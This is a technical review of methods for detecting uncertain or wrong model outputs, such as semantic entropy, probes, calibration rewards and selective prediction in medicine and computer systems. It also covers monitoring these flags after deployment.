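Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when the same question is put to it repeatedly:

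1. Sample $K$ answers to the question, with random sampling switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A separate language model checks whether each of two answers entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. If the entailment holds in both directions, the answers go into the same group.
3. Compute each group's share of the answers, $p_k$.
4. Compute the entropy of those shares:

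$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose the question is when the first adhesive postage stamp went on sale, and five sampled answers are "1840", "In 1840", "The Penny Black came out in 1840", "1837" and "1847". The groups have 3, 1 and 1 members, so their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.371 bits. The entropy would be 0.722 bits if four samples had given 1840 and one 1837, and 0 if all five had agreed. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides the entropy by its largest possible value, here $\log_2 5$, which turns 1.371 into 0.59 and 0.722 into 0.31.

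Five samples can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so the score has seven possible values and many questions will tie. Agreement among five samples is also weak evidence of certainty, because a model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give it five times in a row in about a third of cases. The entropy is calculated for the whole question, so "1840" and "1847" in the stamp example have the same entropy. To score a particular answer, it makes more sense to use its group's share of the samples, which is 0.6 for "1840" and 0.2 for "1847".

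The original method can also weight each answer by its token probabilities when these are available. The version that only counts answers works with closed models.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Five samples with five different meanings require 20 entailment checks on top of the five generations. In a 2024 University of Oxford announcement, Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) develops a Bayesian estimate of the same quantity that requires less computation.

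High entropy can come from an ambiguous question as well as from missing knowledge. For example, "When did the first stamp go on sale?" has different right answers for different countries. Researchers at POSTECH, a South Korean university, try to distinguish the two causes using a model's internal activations. According to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026), their method worked consistently on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

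### Answers with several claims

For a longer answer, the system can split the text into claims and score each one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy in this way. It samples 25 answers to the same prompt, and an entailment model classifies each sample as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral. The claim's score is the entropy of the shares of samples in these three classes, and higher entropy is a stronger sign of a hallucination.

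That score can't distinguish an invented detail that none of the 25 samples mentions from a claim that all 25 support. The entropy is zero in both cases, because the samples are all neutral in the first and all supportive in the second. A claim that 15 samples support and 10 don't mention has an entropy of 0.97 bits, even though it has more support than the invented detail. The share of samples that support a claim would separate the invented detail from the fully supported claim and takes no more computation.

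### Paraphrasing the question

For language models, rewording a question is the counterpart of altering an image. Vipulanandan and colleagues cite two methods, SPUQ (2024) and Semantic-Invariant Perturbation Sampling (2025), that measure how much a model's answers change across paraphrases of a question.

Paraphrasing can reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling misses. Suppose a model answers three wordings of the stamp question three times each, giving 1840 every time for two of the wordings and 1847 every time for the third. The answers to any single wording have an entropy of zero, but the nine pooled answers have an entropy of 0.918 bits. This is the same calculation as for a deep ensemble, with wordings in place of networks. The average entropy within each wording is zero, so all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between wordings. Asking five paraphrases once each takes as many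 answers as asking one question five times, plus the work of writing the paraphrases.

A paraphrase has to keep the same correct answer, just as an altered image has to keep the same label. Adding "in the United States" to the stamp question changes the correct answer to 1847. Kalita and Singh found that, for image classifiers, altered inputs added little information beyond the original confidence, so a builder should check that paraphrases do better than plain repetition before relying on them.

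### Probes trained on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as its input. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ and converts it to a probability:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

A probe can be trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Vipulanandan and colleagues used such a probe as a baseline and say it works well on questions like those in its training data but poorly on other kinds.

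*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains the probe to predict semantic entropy instead, so nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. Sampling is needed only to make the training data. After that, a single pass through the model is enough, as *SEReDeEP* (2025) notes. But because the probe imitates semantic entropy, it will tend to miss the same errors.

Newer methods aim for finer detail or less training. MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* describes small modules that score individual fragments of an answer without changing how the model generates it. Researchers at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, built them with other institutions. A team at Sapienza University of Rome computes a score from the model's own calculations, without any training. The Decoder's *When language models hallucinate they leave spilled energy in their own math* reports that this method generalises better than earlier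 approaches. All these methods need access to the model's internal computations, which a company offering a closed model may not provide.

### A second model as judge

A second model, the judge, can rate an answer directly or compare it with a trusted document or other sampled answers. The prompt-based version of SelfCheckGPT (2023) compares the answer with other samples. These methods need only text, and the compute they require depends on the judge. The judge's errors affect the score, and a judge trained on much the same text as the first model may repeat its misconceptions.

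| Score | What it needs | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Output probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few tokens |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | Several more answers and entailment checks |
| Probe | Internal activations and training examples | Almost none |
| Second model | Text only | At least one run of the judge |

### How well the scores find wrong answers

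In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared scores based on repeated sampling, using four open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC on four question sets: SQuAD, NQ-Open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

| Score | 5 samples | 8 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE | 0.694 | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.677 | 0.706 | 0.701 |
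| Entropy of the observed shares | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.705 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.654 | 0.660 | 0.671 |

Pan and colleagues' own method, SHADE, is meant to account for meanings that the samples missed, using an idea that goes back to Good and Turing. The basic form of this idea estimates the chance that the next sample will have a new meaning as the share of samples whose meaning occurred only once. For the stamp question, that share is two in five, or 40%. SHADE combines a refined version of this estimate with a measure of how similar the answers are to one another.

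Judged against 100 samples, SHADE's estimate of the number of meanings from five samples was off by 2.9 on average, compared with 4.2 for a plain count. The better estimates did not reliably help find more errors. SHADE beat the simple scores at this by about 0.02 with five samples, matched them with eight and fell slightly behind with ten.

Even these differences may not mean much. The paper lists "discrete semantic entropy" as a separate baseline, with an average of 0.616 at eight samples, but by the paper's definition this should be the same as the entropy of the observed shares, which scored 0.703. This unexplained gap is several times larger than SHADE's advantage.

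All the values are also modest, well below the MSP's average of 0.88 on Kalita and Singh's image classifiers, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

### The University of Miami method

Vipulanandan and colleagues, at the University of Miami, argue that semantic entropy relies too heavily on answer probabilities that may themselves be unstable. Their method works as follows:

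1. Sample several answers (ten in their worked example), record the probability $p$ of each, and group them by meaning.
2. Estimate how unstable each probability is. The method fits a smooth curve to the probabilities, treats the curve as a state of a simulated quantum system, and calculates how the system's states would shift under a small disturbance. The mathematics comes from quantum physics, but it runs on an ordinary graphics card.
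3. Replace each $p$ with the value $\hat p$ that maximises

$$-\log\bigl(\hat p^2 + (1-\hat p)^2\bigr) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{UQ}(p)}\,\text{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$$

4. Add up the adjusted probabilities within each meaning to get $p_k$, and compute the quadratic Rényi entropy, $-\log \sum_k p_k^2$.

The first term in step 3 is largest at $\hat p = 0.5$, and the second penalises moving away from the original value. Probabilities with higher estimated instability, $\text{UQ}(p)$, therefore move further towards 0.5.

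In the worked example, the question is which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Five of the ten samples were "Saudi Arabia", and the other five each named a different country. The paper claims that the adjustment lowers the entropy and makes "Saudi Arabia" more probable, but in its own figures the share of "Saudi Arabia" falls from 88.8% to 85.9% and the Rényi entropy rises from 0.34 to 0.43 bits. The final value is below the ordinary semantic entropy of 0.75 bits only because Rényi entropy can never exceed the ordinary kind.

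The result in this example also depends heavily on the weighting. Counting the samples would give "Saudi Arabia" a 50% share, and the entropy would be 2.16 bits. The paper instead weights each sample by its probability, so an answer that is both likely and often repeated gains weight for both reasons.

The evaluation covers 116 combinations of model, question set, answer length and numerical precision. The method usually matched or beat ordinary semantic entropy, p(True) and the probe trained on right and wrong answers, including on models compressed to 4-bit precision. But the summary is based on how often each method won, regardless of margin. The combinations also share models and questions, so they aren't independent tests. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Vipulanandan and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ on much larger ones. Their method also requires token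 probabilities, which rules out many closed models.

### CURA and clinical notes

A language model can also serve as an ordinary classifier, which avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) predict yes-or-no outcomes from hospital notes, such as whether a patient will die within seven days of discharge. They fine-tune a medical language model, freeze it, and train several small networks on its features. They then average the networks' outputs to get the predicted risk $\bar p$.

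CURA adds two terms to the usual loss. The first compares the model's uncertainty with its error on each patient:

$$L_{\text{ind}} = -(1-a)\ln u - a\ln(1-u)$$

Here $a$ is the probability given to the true outcome and $u$ is the entropy of the prediction, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With a predicted risk of 2%, $u$ is 0.14. The loss term is about 0.19 if the patient survives and 1.92 if the patient dies, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. By itself, the term doesn't reward accurate probabilities. For patients with a true risk of 10%, its average is lowest when the model predicts about 1%, and the usual loss has to counteract this.

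The second term pulls each prediction towards the share of similar patients who had the outcome, with more weight where that share is close to half. Wang and colleagues show that this amounts to training with soft labels. It softens each label according to similar patients, which label smoothing does not do.

For seven-day mortality predictions, CURA lowered AURC from 0.008 to 0.002 and raised the AUROC for separating patients who died from those who survived from 0.852 to 0.892. A deep ensemble had an AURC of 0.007. Most of the drop in AURC came from the first term, which alone lowered it to 0.003. The improvement was smaller for early discharge, where AURC fell from 0.007 to 0.006.

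The probabilities are less convincing. The next table shows their log loss (lower is better). The last column shows the log loss from predicting the average risk for every patient, calculated from the share of patients with each outcome.

| Outcome | Share of patients | Without CURA's terms | Deep ensemble | CURA | Average risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 0.88% | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
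| Death within 30 days | 2.87% | 0.231 | 0.215 | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.056 | 0.044 |

CURA did better than the competing methods on all three outcomes but worse than the program that ignores the notes. One likely reason is that all the models were trained with extra weight on the rare outcome, which inflates their risk estimates. Platt scaling might correct much of this, but the main comparison doesn't include any calibration method applied after training.

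Wang and colleagues also measure false reassurance, the share of patients who had the outcome even though the model gave them both a risk and an uncertainty below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate on four of five tasks. An uncertainty below 0.1 corresponds to a risk below about 1.3%, so a model can lower its rate just by giving fewer patients a very low risk. The data came from one medical centre, and the method has not yet been extended to models that write out their reasoning.

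### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Training can also change how a model handles uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that common benchmarks encourage guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, guessing never lowers the score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong over three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

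The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence target $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only if $p$ is above $t$. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The rule is Chow's rule in different units. If one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 25 right, and another answers only 50 and gets 23 right, their ordinary scores are 25 and 23. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the first model scores −50 and the second −4.

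OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This works only to the extent that the model's uncertainty reflects its errors. Penalizing wrong answers changes how confident a model must be to answer, but doesn't improve how it ranks answers by confidence, so a model will still give a false answer that it assigns 99% confidence. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) objects that a threshold treats all responses above it alike. With a threshold of 75%, answers with 76% and 99% confidence look the same to the user.

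In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) study prompts that state the rewards for answering and abstaining and add principles that encourage humility. A developer can try these prompts without retraining the model.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outputs more than others. If only right answers get a reward, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. The MIT News article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, which trains a model to state its confidence in each answer. According to the article, the method makes the stated confidence more reliable without reducing performance.

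A reward of this kind can combine correctness with the Brier score. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$c - (q-c)^2$$

If an answer has a true probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the best expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$, and the model could reach the maximum of zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the expected combined reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

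Unlike a fixed penalty, this keeps the difference between 76% and 99% confidence, and the builder can choose the threshold later. However, the reward applies only to the training questions. As with temperature scaling, good calibration on those questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on others, so the builder needs to test stated confidences on questions from the intended use.

### When the model repeats the same wrong answer

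Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered "2" or "3", but the word has only one. Answers split between two values have an entropy of at most 1 bit, while the stamp question had an entropy of 1.371 bits, and its most common answer was right. A threshold on semantic entropy would therefore flag the stamp question before the letter count, whose answers were all wrong.

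Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged in the University of Oxford announcement that semantic entropy will not catch consistent mistakes, and said that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. More samples can't solve this problem, because if a model's answers to two questions follow exactly the same pattern, any score computed from those answers alone will be the same for both, even if the favoured answer is right for one and wrong for the other.

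Detecting such errors requires outside information, such as a document, a calculation, a labelled example or another model. Comparing models' answers can reveal errors. In Kalai and colleagues' second example, three chatbots gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, so at least two were wrong. But models can also share an error. On the letter count, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed much like DeepSeek-V3. These tests date from 2025, and newer models may count the letters correctly but can still repeat other mistakes.

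Researchers at MIT add a standard measure of aleatoric uncertainty to a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to reflect how far a model is from the best possible one. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reports that on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and mathematics, the sum identified unreliable answers better than either measure alone. The epistemic measure can flag some confident errors that the aleatoric measure might miss.

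### Confidence over long tasks

Small error rates add up when a model works through many steps. If each of 50 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 61%. In practice the steps aren't independent, because the model builds on its earlier output. *Reliability Scales Inversely* argues that hallucinations compound this way, and faster in bigger models.

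The confidence of a single step in a long task is hard to interpret because the step may rely on an earlier error. Suppose a model misreads an invoice total in step 3 and uses it correctly in step 40. Resampling step 40 with the earlier text unchanged will give the same result each time, so the semantic entropy will be close to zero. Restarting the whole task several times could expose the misreading, but five runs take five times the compute, and if the misreading is systematic, all five will contain it.

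It takes less work to score the claims that later steps depend on as soon as they appear, and to check the important ones against an outside source. A score that works on short questions may not work on long tasks, so it has to be tested on complete tasks. The studies by Pan et al. and Vipulanandan et al. used short factual questions or brief mathematical problems and models of at most 13 billion parameters, so their comparisons provide little evidence about the much larger models that now carry out long tasks.

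## Using the flags after deployment

A threshold that worked on validation data must also work on the cases that arrive after deployment and for the people who handle the flags. To test this, the builder can run the system silently beside the existing process, decide who takes the flagged cases, release the system in stages, and keep checking a random sample of the unflagged answers. If the results change, the builder recalibrates or retrains the model.

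### The silent run

In a silent run, the classifier processes every new case but nobody sees its answers. At the post office, clerks go on sorting letters. The system records each image, the classifier's answer and confidence score, and whether it would have flagged the letter. The builder later compares these records with the clerks' decisions.

A silent run provides labels for the answers that the system would accept. These labels are harder to get once clerks stop reading those letters. The clerks' decisions are also independent of the classifier, but they can still be wrong. When a clerk and the classifier disagree, a second clerk should read the letter without knowing which answer came from the classifier. A small sample of the letters on which they agree needs the same check.

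The builder can use these records to reset the threshold for local conditions. The people who will rely on the answers should set the target. In *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, a 2022 study of cancer pathology reports, state cancer registries agreed on an error limit of 3%. The researchers tried thresholds in steps of 0.001 and chose the lowest one that gave at least 97% accuracy on validation data. The study is close to real use, but this method leaves no margin for chance variation.

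### Who or what takes the flagged cases

Handing flagged cases to a fallback helps only if the fallback is more accurate on them than the classifier. In the earlier example with 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the system flagged 1,140 cases, and the classifier was right on 980 of them, or 86%. A clerk would have to get more than 86% of those letters right to reduce errors. The clerk's accuracy on ordinary mail is a poor guide, because people also find many of the flagged letters hard to read. To measure the clerk's accuracy on flagged letters, the builder needs an independent answer for each letter in a sample of them, for instance from a database of addresses.

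Reviewers' time is also limited, and the best way to divide cases between reviewers and the model can change with conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson et al., 2026) uses estimates of epistemic uncertainty to switch between policies for handing over cases, and reports better results than existing methods on fraud detection.

Some systems can't wait for a person to check a flagged prediction, so they need an automatic fallback. *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the fallback by how much time and computation it needs. A slow simulation should run only after a prediction is flagged. A simple rule can run at the same time as the model, so that a safe decision is ready if the prediction is flagged. The fallback can also be another model. In *The Case for Uncertainty-Governed Predictor Hierarchies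 in ML for Systems* (Zarkos, Stojkovic and colleagues), a fast decision tree handles most cases and passes the uncertain ones to a slower, more accurate neural network.

### Releasing in stages and checking accepted answers

The system can start at one post office, with clerks still reading every letter. If the results match the silent run, that office can use the system's accepted answers without a clerk checking them, and then more offices can do the same. The builder should write down beforehand what error rate would stop the release, and keep a way to send every letter back to the clerks.

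Once accepted letters go straight through, clerks see only the flagged ones, so they can't detect confident errors. Suppose two offices each flag 1,140 letters, of which 160 have wrong answers. One office has 40 errors among its accepted letters and the other has 400, but the clerks can't tell this from the flagged letters.

A hospital that checks only the flagged predictions can overestimate how well the flags catch errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a fine-tuned medical model made 34 errors on 1,000 brain images. The system withheld 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong, so 22 errors remained among the 982 it accepted. Checking only the 18 withheld predictions would show that two-thirds of the flags were justified, but it would not reveal the errors the flags missed.

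The remedy is to label a random sample of accepted answers. If a share $e$ of them is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

For $e = 0.5\%$, it takes 598 checks to reach a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. An office that checks 30 accepted letters a day would need about 20 days. If 5% of accepted answers suddenly became wrong, the same daily check would have a 79% chance of finding an error on the first day.

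Finding one error is easier than measuring a change in the error rate. At an error rate of 0.5%, 600 checks turn up three errors on average. If the rate hasn't changed, an alarm set at eight or more errors would go off in about 1% of such rounds. It would detect a rise to 2% about nine times in ten, but a rise to 1% only about a quarter of the time. To detect a doubling reliably, a builder has to check several thousand answers.

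The auditor should not see the classifier's answer. If auditors who see it overlook half of its errors, 600 checks have only a 78% chance of finding at least one error when the error rate is 0.5%.

Sampling some confidence levels more heavily makes better use of the checks, as long as the builder corrects for it. Suppose 8,000 accepted answers have a confidence above 0.99 and 1,000 have a lower one. The auditor checks 300 from each group and finds one error in the first and nine in the second. The estimated number of errors is

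$$8{,}000\times\frac{1}{300}+1{,}000\times\frac{9}{300}\approx 57$$

That is 0.63% of the accepted answers, whereas the uncorrected share would be 1.7% (ten errors in 600 checks). Checking each confidence level separately can also reveal problems that an overall figure hides. QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) compared eight uncertainty methods on pulse sensor data and found that such local checks gave practically useful information that the usual overall measures did not.

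An audit should also count each kind of error separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier on images of the gut after a change in resolution. When the system accepted only the most confident 25% of cases, accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. Most of the gain came from healthy cases, 98.5% of which the classifier now identified correctly. It still classified 39% of the accepted abnormal cases as normal.

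### What the builder can watch without labels

Labels arrive slowly, so it helps to watch signals that don't need them. Each one can miss an important kind of failure.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | More cases with low confidence | Confident errors |
| Distribution of scores | Changes in confidence that don't cross the threshold | Errors with ordinary-looking scores |
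| Input drift | Unfamiliar inputs, even when confidence stays high | Changes in the right answer for the same input |
| Estimated accuracy | The likely size of a drop | Any drop that the scores don't reflect |

The scanner example shows that signals based on confidence can miss a drop in accuracy. The network's calibrated confidence stayed at 0.90 for every image while its accuracy fell to 70%. The flag rate and the distribution of scores would not change, and the average calibrated confidence, which is the simplest estimate of accuracy, would still be 90%.

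A check for input drift would probably notice the pale scans. One such check trains a classifier to tell recent images from old ones. If the classifier does much better than chance, the inputs have changed. But the check may also react to a harmless change, such as a new colour of envelope. And it would miss cases where the right answers change but the inputs don't, such as when fraudsters learn to make purchases that look exactly like ordinary ones.

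The overall flag rate can also hide a small group of new cases. *SelANet*, a 2023 study of sleep apnea, tested a classifier on a breathing disturbance that resembles apnea but was not one of the classifier's classes. The system rejected 49% of these samples and accepted 43% as normal, while it rejected 19% of ordinary samples. If the new samples made up 5% of 500 samples a day, the flag rate would rise only from 18.8% to 20.3%. This increase would be hard to notice because chance alone typically moves the daily rate by about 1.7 points. About 13 of the 25 new samples would be accepted each day.

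Gohil and colleagues suggest retraining when most of the requests in a given period are uncertain. That would avoid unnecessary retraining, but if a system normally flags 5% of requests, waiting for a majority is too slow. A lasting rise to 15% is already worth investigating.

### Tests on computer systems

Gohil and colleagues tested their approach on three tasks in which a wrong prediction wastes hardware or slows a service. The first was to predict how much memory bandwidth a new server design would use. They trained six ordinary models on 1.2 million measurements from four types of Google server. The models' average errors were 7% to 9% on those types but 56% to 94% on a fifth, called Amber.

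They also trained a Bayesian neural network, which treats its weights as uncertain and repeats each prediction with different randomly drawn weights. The spread of these predictions, in gigabytes per second, is the uncertainty.

| Training servers | Test servers | Average error | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types | Same four types | 8.7% | 1.2 |
| Four types | Amber | 47.7% | 15.6 |
| Quartz and Topaz | Jade | 12.8% | 1.9 |
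| Quartz and Topaz | Opal | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Quartz and Topaz | Amber | 56.0% | 15.0 |

The network's uncertainty was high for the new server it predicted badly and fairly low for the two it predicted well. An engineer could therefore use its predictions for designs like Jade and run a slow simulation for designs like Amber. But only one type of server caused a failure, so the test gives little evidence of how often the flag would miss a failure.

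The second task was to divide processors among the parts of a simulated social network running on seven machines. An existing model called Sinan had been trained on loads of up to about 150 users, and at 450 users more than 22% of requests violated the service's speed target. Gohil and colleagues added a version of conformal prediction that switched from Sinan to a simple scaling rule when the prediction interval was too wide. Violations fell by 2% to 11%, apparently in percentage points, with similar processor use. A more cautious rule had the fewest violations but allocated up to three times as many processors. Gohil and colleagues also tested the simple scaling rule on its own, which is an important check because that rule may be making most of the decisions under heavy load.

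The third task was to predict whether a request to a storage drive would be slow. The decision had to take a few microseconds, which ruled out a Bayesian network that took 238 microseconds. Conformal prediction took about 500 microseconds with 1,000 calibration examples, and with 100 examples it flagged 99.84% of requests. Computing the distance from the average training input took about 7 microseconds. The system sent each flagged request to two drives and used the first reply.

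The system flagged 5% of requests with ordinary Euclidean distance and 17% with Mahalanobis distance. The slowest 0.1% of responses became 56% faster with the first and 57% faster with the second. A false flag does little harm here, since it only duplicates a request. The requests came from three-minute recordings of real traffic at Alibaba, Microsoft and Tencent, which other researchers had altered to put more stress on the drives. All three tasks therefore used recorded data or test machines rather than a live service.

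### TRUECAM and lung cancer slides

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, describe TRUECAM, a system that combines several of the methods covered so far. It tells apart two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, from microscope slides. A slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the system cuts it into tiles and combines the results:

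1. It limits the size of the weights in each layer and replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. This gives an uncertainty score in a single run.
2. It discards tiles that help little to distinguish the two cancers, such as scar tissue or inflammation.
3. It flags slides that appear to show something other than the two cancers.
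4. It applies split conformal prediction to the remaining slides. A set that contains both cancers counts as abstaining.

For the distances to mean anything, the features $h(x)$ have to keep different inputs apart:

$$L_1\,\|x_1-x_2\| \;\le\; \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

The left side prevents very different slides from getting nearly the same features. Limiting the weights guarantees only the right side, so the evidence that the method can spot unfamiliar slides comes mainly from the experiments.

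In the main test, an ordinary network misclassified about 14 of 89 patients. TRUECAM, set to a 5% error level, misclassified fewer than four and abstained on about 15. Abstaining accounts for only part of the improvement, because the new final layer and the removal of tiles had already raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%, cutting the errors to roughly nine.

A stricter limit required far more abstention. At a 1% error level, a version without tile removal was wrong on 1.9% of the patients it answered, or about one in 50, though Zhang and colleagues describe this as about one error per 100 patients. Their figures imply that this version gave a single correct answer for only about 37 of the 89 patients, and for about 66 of 316 in a second dataset.

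The small calibration set may be one reason. With 100 calibration patients and a 1% error level, the conformal threshold is the largest calibration score, so one unusual or mislabelled patient can set the threshold for everyone.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed in slides of healthy tissue from near the tumours, which the classifier could only label as one of two cancers. When half the slides were healthy and the system did not screen them out, set coverage fell from 95% to 48%. Screening out 98% of the healthy slides raised it to 93%, but the system also rejected 13% of the cancer slides. Networks built on large pretrained pathology models separated healthy slides from cancer slides better. Conformal risk control brought set coverage back to about 95% by enlarging the sets. This corrects average coverage, but the set for a healthy slide that passes the screen still cannot contain the correct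 label.

The researchers evaluated TRUECAM using 3,123 slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. It improved a network trained from scratch, and it improved pretrained models in 15 of 16 comparisons while using about 40% fewer tiles. The researchers trained the models on 65% of these slides and tested them on others from the same hospital. The result therefore suggests that the method works when a new hospital trains its own model, but it does not show that a model trained elsewhere would work in Hong Kong. The main measures, balanced accuracy and an F1 score, test the classifier more than its abstentions.

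### Chest X-rays and the lack of live evidence

ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026) tests abstention on public collections, using 11,212 images from NIH ChestX-ray14, 8,185 from MIMIC-CXR and 5,000 from PadChest. The system checks for four conditions and can abstain on each one separately when the entropy of its prediction is too high. On the NIH images, abstaining on 30% of predictions raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on patients with and without a condition) by 0.04 to 0.09. Abstaining also helped when the model was trained on some collections and tested on another.

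*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports a gain of 0.07 to 0.09 and a 25% to 36% reduction in balanced error for what appears to be the published version. These figures imply a balanced error of very roughly 0.2 among the accepted answers, which is still high for a system meant to work without a radiologist.

The system may also save less work than it appears to. Yesil notes that radiologists would have to interpret the 30% of predictions that the system withholds, but they would have to open an image if any of its four predictions were flagged. They would open 30% of the images if the same ones were flagged for all four conditions, and 76% if the flags were independent.

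Both medical studies used existing images, and the flags did not affect any patient's care. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how pathologists would use or override the system, and call for studies that follow new patients. The closest evidence from live use is a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, reported by Lång and colleagues in 2023, in which software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the highest-risk images and one read the rest. The radiologists did 44% less reading and found slightly more cancers than under the usual system, in which two radiologists read every image. But the score measured the risk of cancer rather than the chance that the software was wrong, and a person still read every image.

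### How people respond to flags

Estimates of a system's benefit usually assume that reviewers correct every flagged error and behave as they would on their own. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), using images from wildlife conservation. They varied whether participants were told that the system had passed a case to them and whether participants saw its prediction. People did significantly better when they knew about the handover but did not see the prediction. A flagged prediction is more likely than most to be wrong, so showing it may bias the reviewer towards a wrong answer. The interface could ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the prediction.

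People may also trust a wrong answer that has no flag. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

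That experiment did not use confidence flags, so it can't show whether the absence of a flag makes people even more trusting. It does suggest that asking a person to approve every answer is a weak safeguard against confident errors. An organisation can measure how many of these errors its reviewers catch by occasionally inserting cases with a known answer and an unflagged wrong prediction. Someone has to remove these test cases before they affect a real decision.

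### Unequal flags and unequal benefits

A system can flag one group more often and can also miss more of that group's errors. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). Abstaining more often usually raised average accuracy but could also widen the gaps between groups, and in some groups accuracy among the accepted answers fell. This happens when a group's errors tend to have high confidence scores, because a stricter threshold then removes more right answers than wrong ones.

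Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate in each of two groups, and the flags catch 80% of the errors in one group and 40% in the other. If reviewers correct every flagged error, the final error rates are 2% and 6%, so using the flags creates a gap between the groups that was not there before.

Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gap in accuracy between racial groups was 38% smaller with TRUECAM than with the ordinary network on one dataset, and 78% smaller on the other. They also compared the average size of the conformal sets across groups. With two classes and no empty sets, an average size of 1.2 means that the system abstains on 20% of patients, so groups with a larger average size get more abstentions. At a 10% error level, the gap in average size shrank by 42% and 27% between racial groups, and by 52% and 73% between men and women.

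These results are encouraging but uncertain. One dataset grouped its patients as white, "others" and "not reported", and a gap involving patients of unknown race is hard to interpret. Only 98 of its 941 patients were in the "others" group, so a test set of 89 would include about nine of them.

A system can also abstain more often for some diagnoses than for others. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Classification of Adamantinomatous Craniopharyngioma from Preoperative MRI*, a very small 2023 study of a brain tumour, reported rates implying that its system abstained on 10 of 18 patients without the tumour and 2 of 17 with it. In a clinic, patients without the tumour would then face most of the delay.

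For each group, the builder should therefore track the flag rate, the error rate among accepted answers and the final error rate after review. A purely random audit contains too few cases from small groups. For example, if a group makes up 2% of accepted answers, 600 checks will include only about 12 cases from it. The auditor should sample more cases from small groups and correct the overall estimate as before.

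### Returning cases to the training data

Reviewers' answers on flagged cases are useful training data. Zhang and colleagues propose that pathologists label the slides that TRUECAM flags, so that later versions can handle more kinds of slides. Gohil and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to select examples for retraining, which could also keep the training set small.

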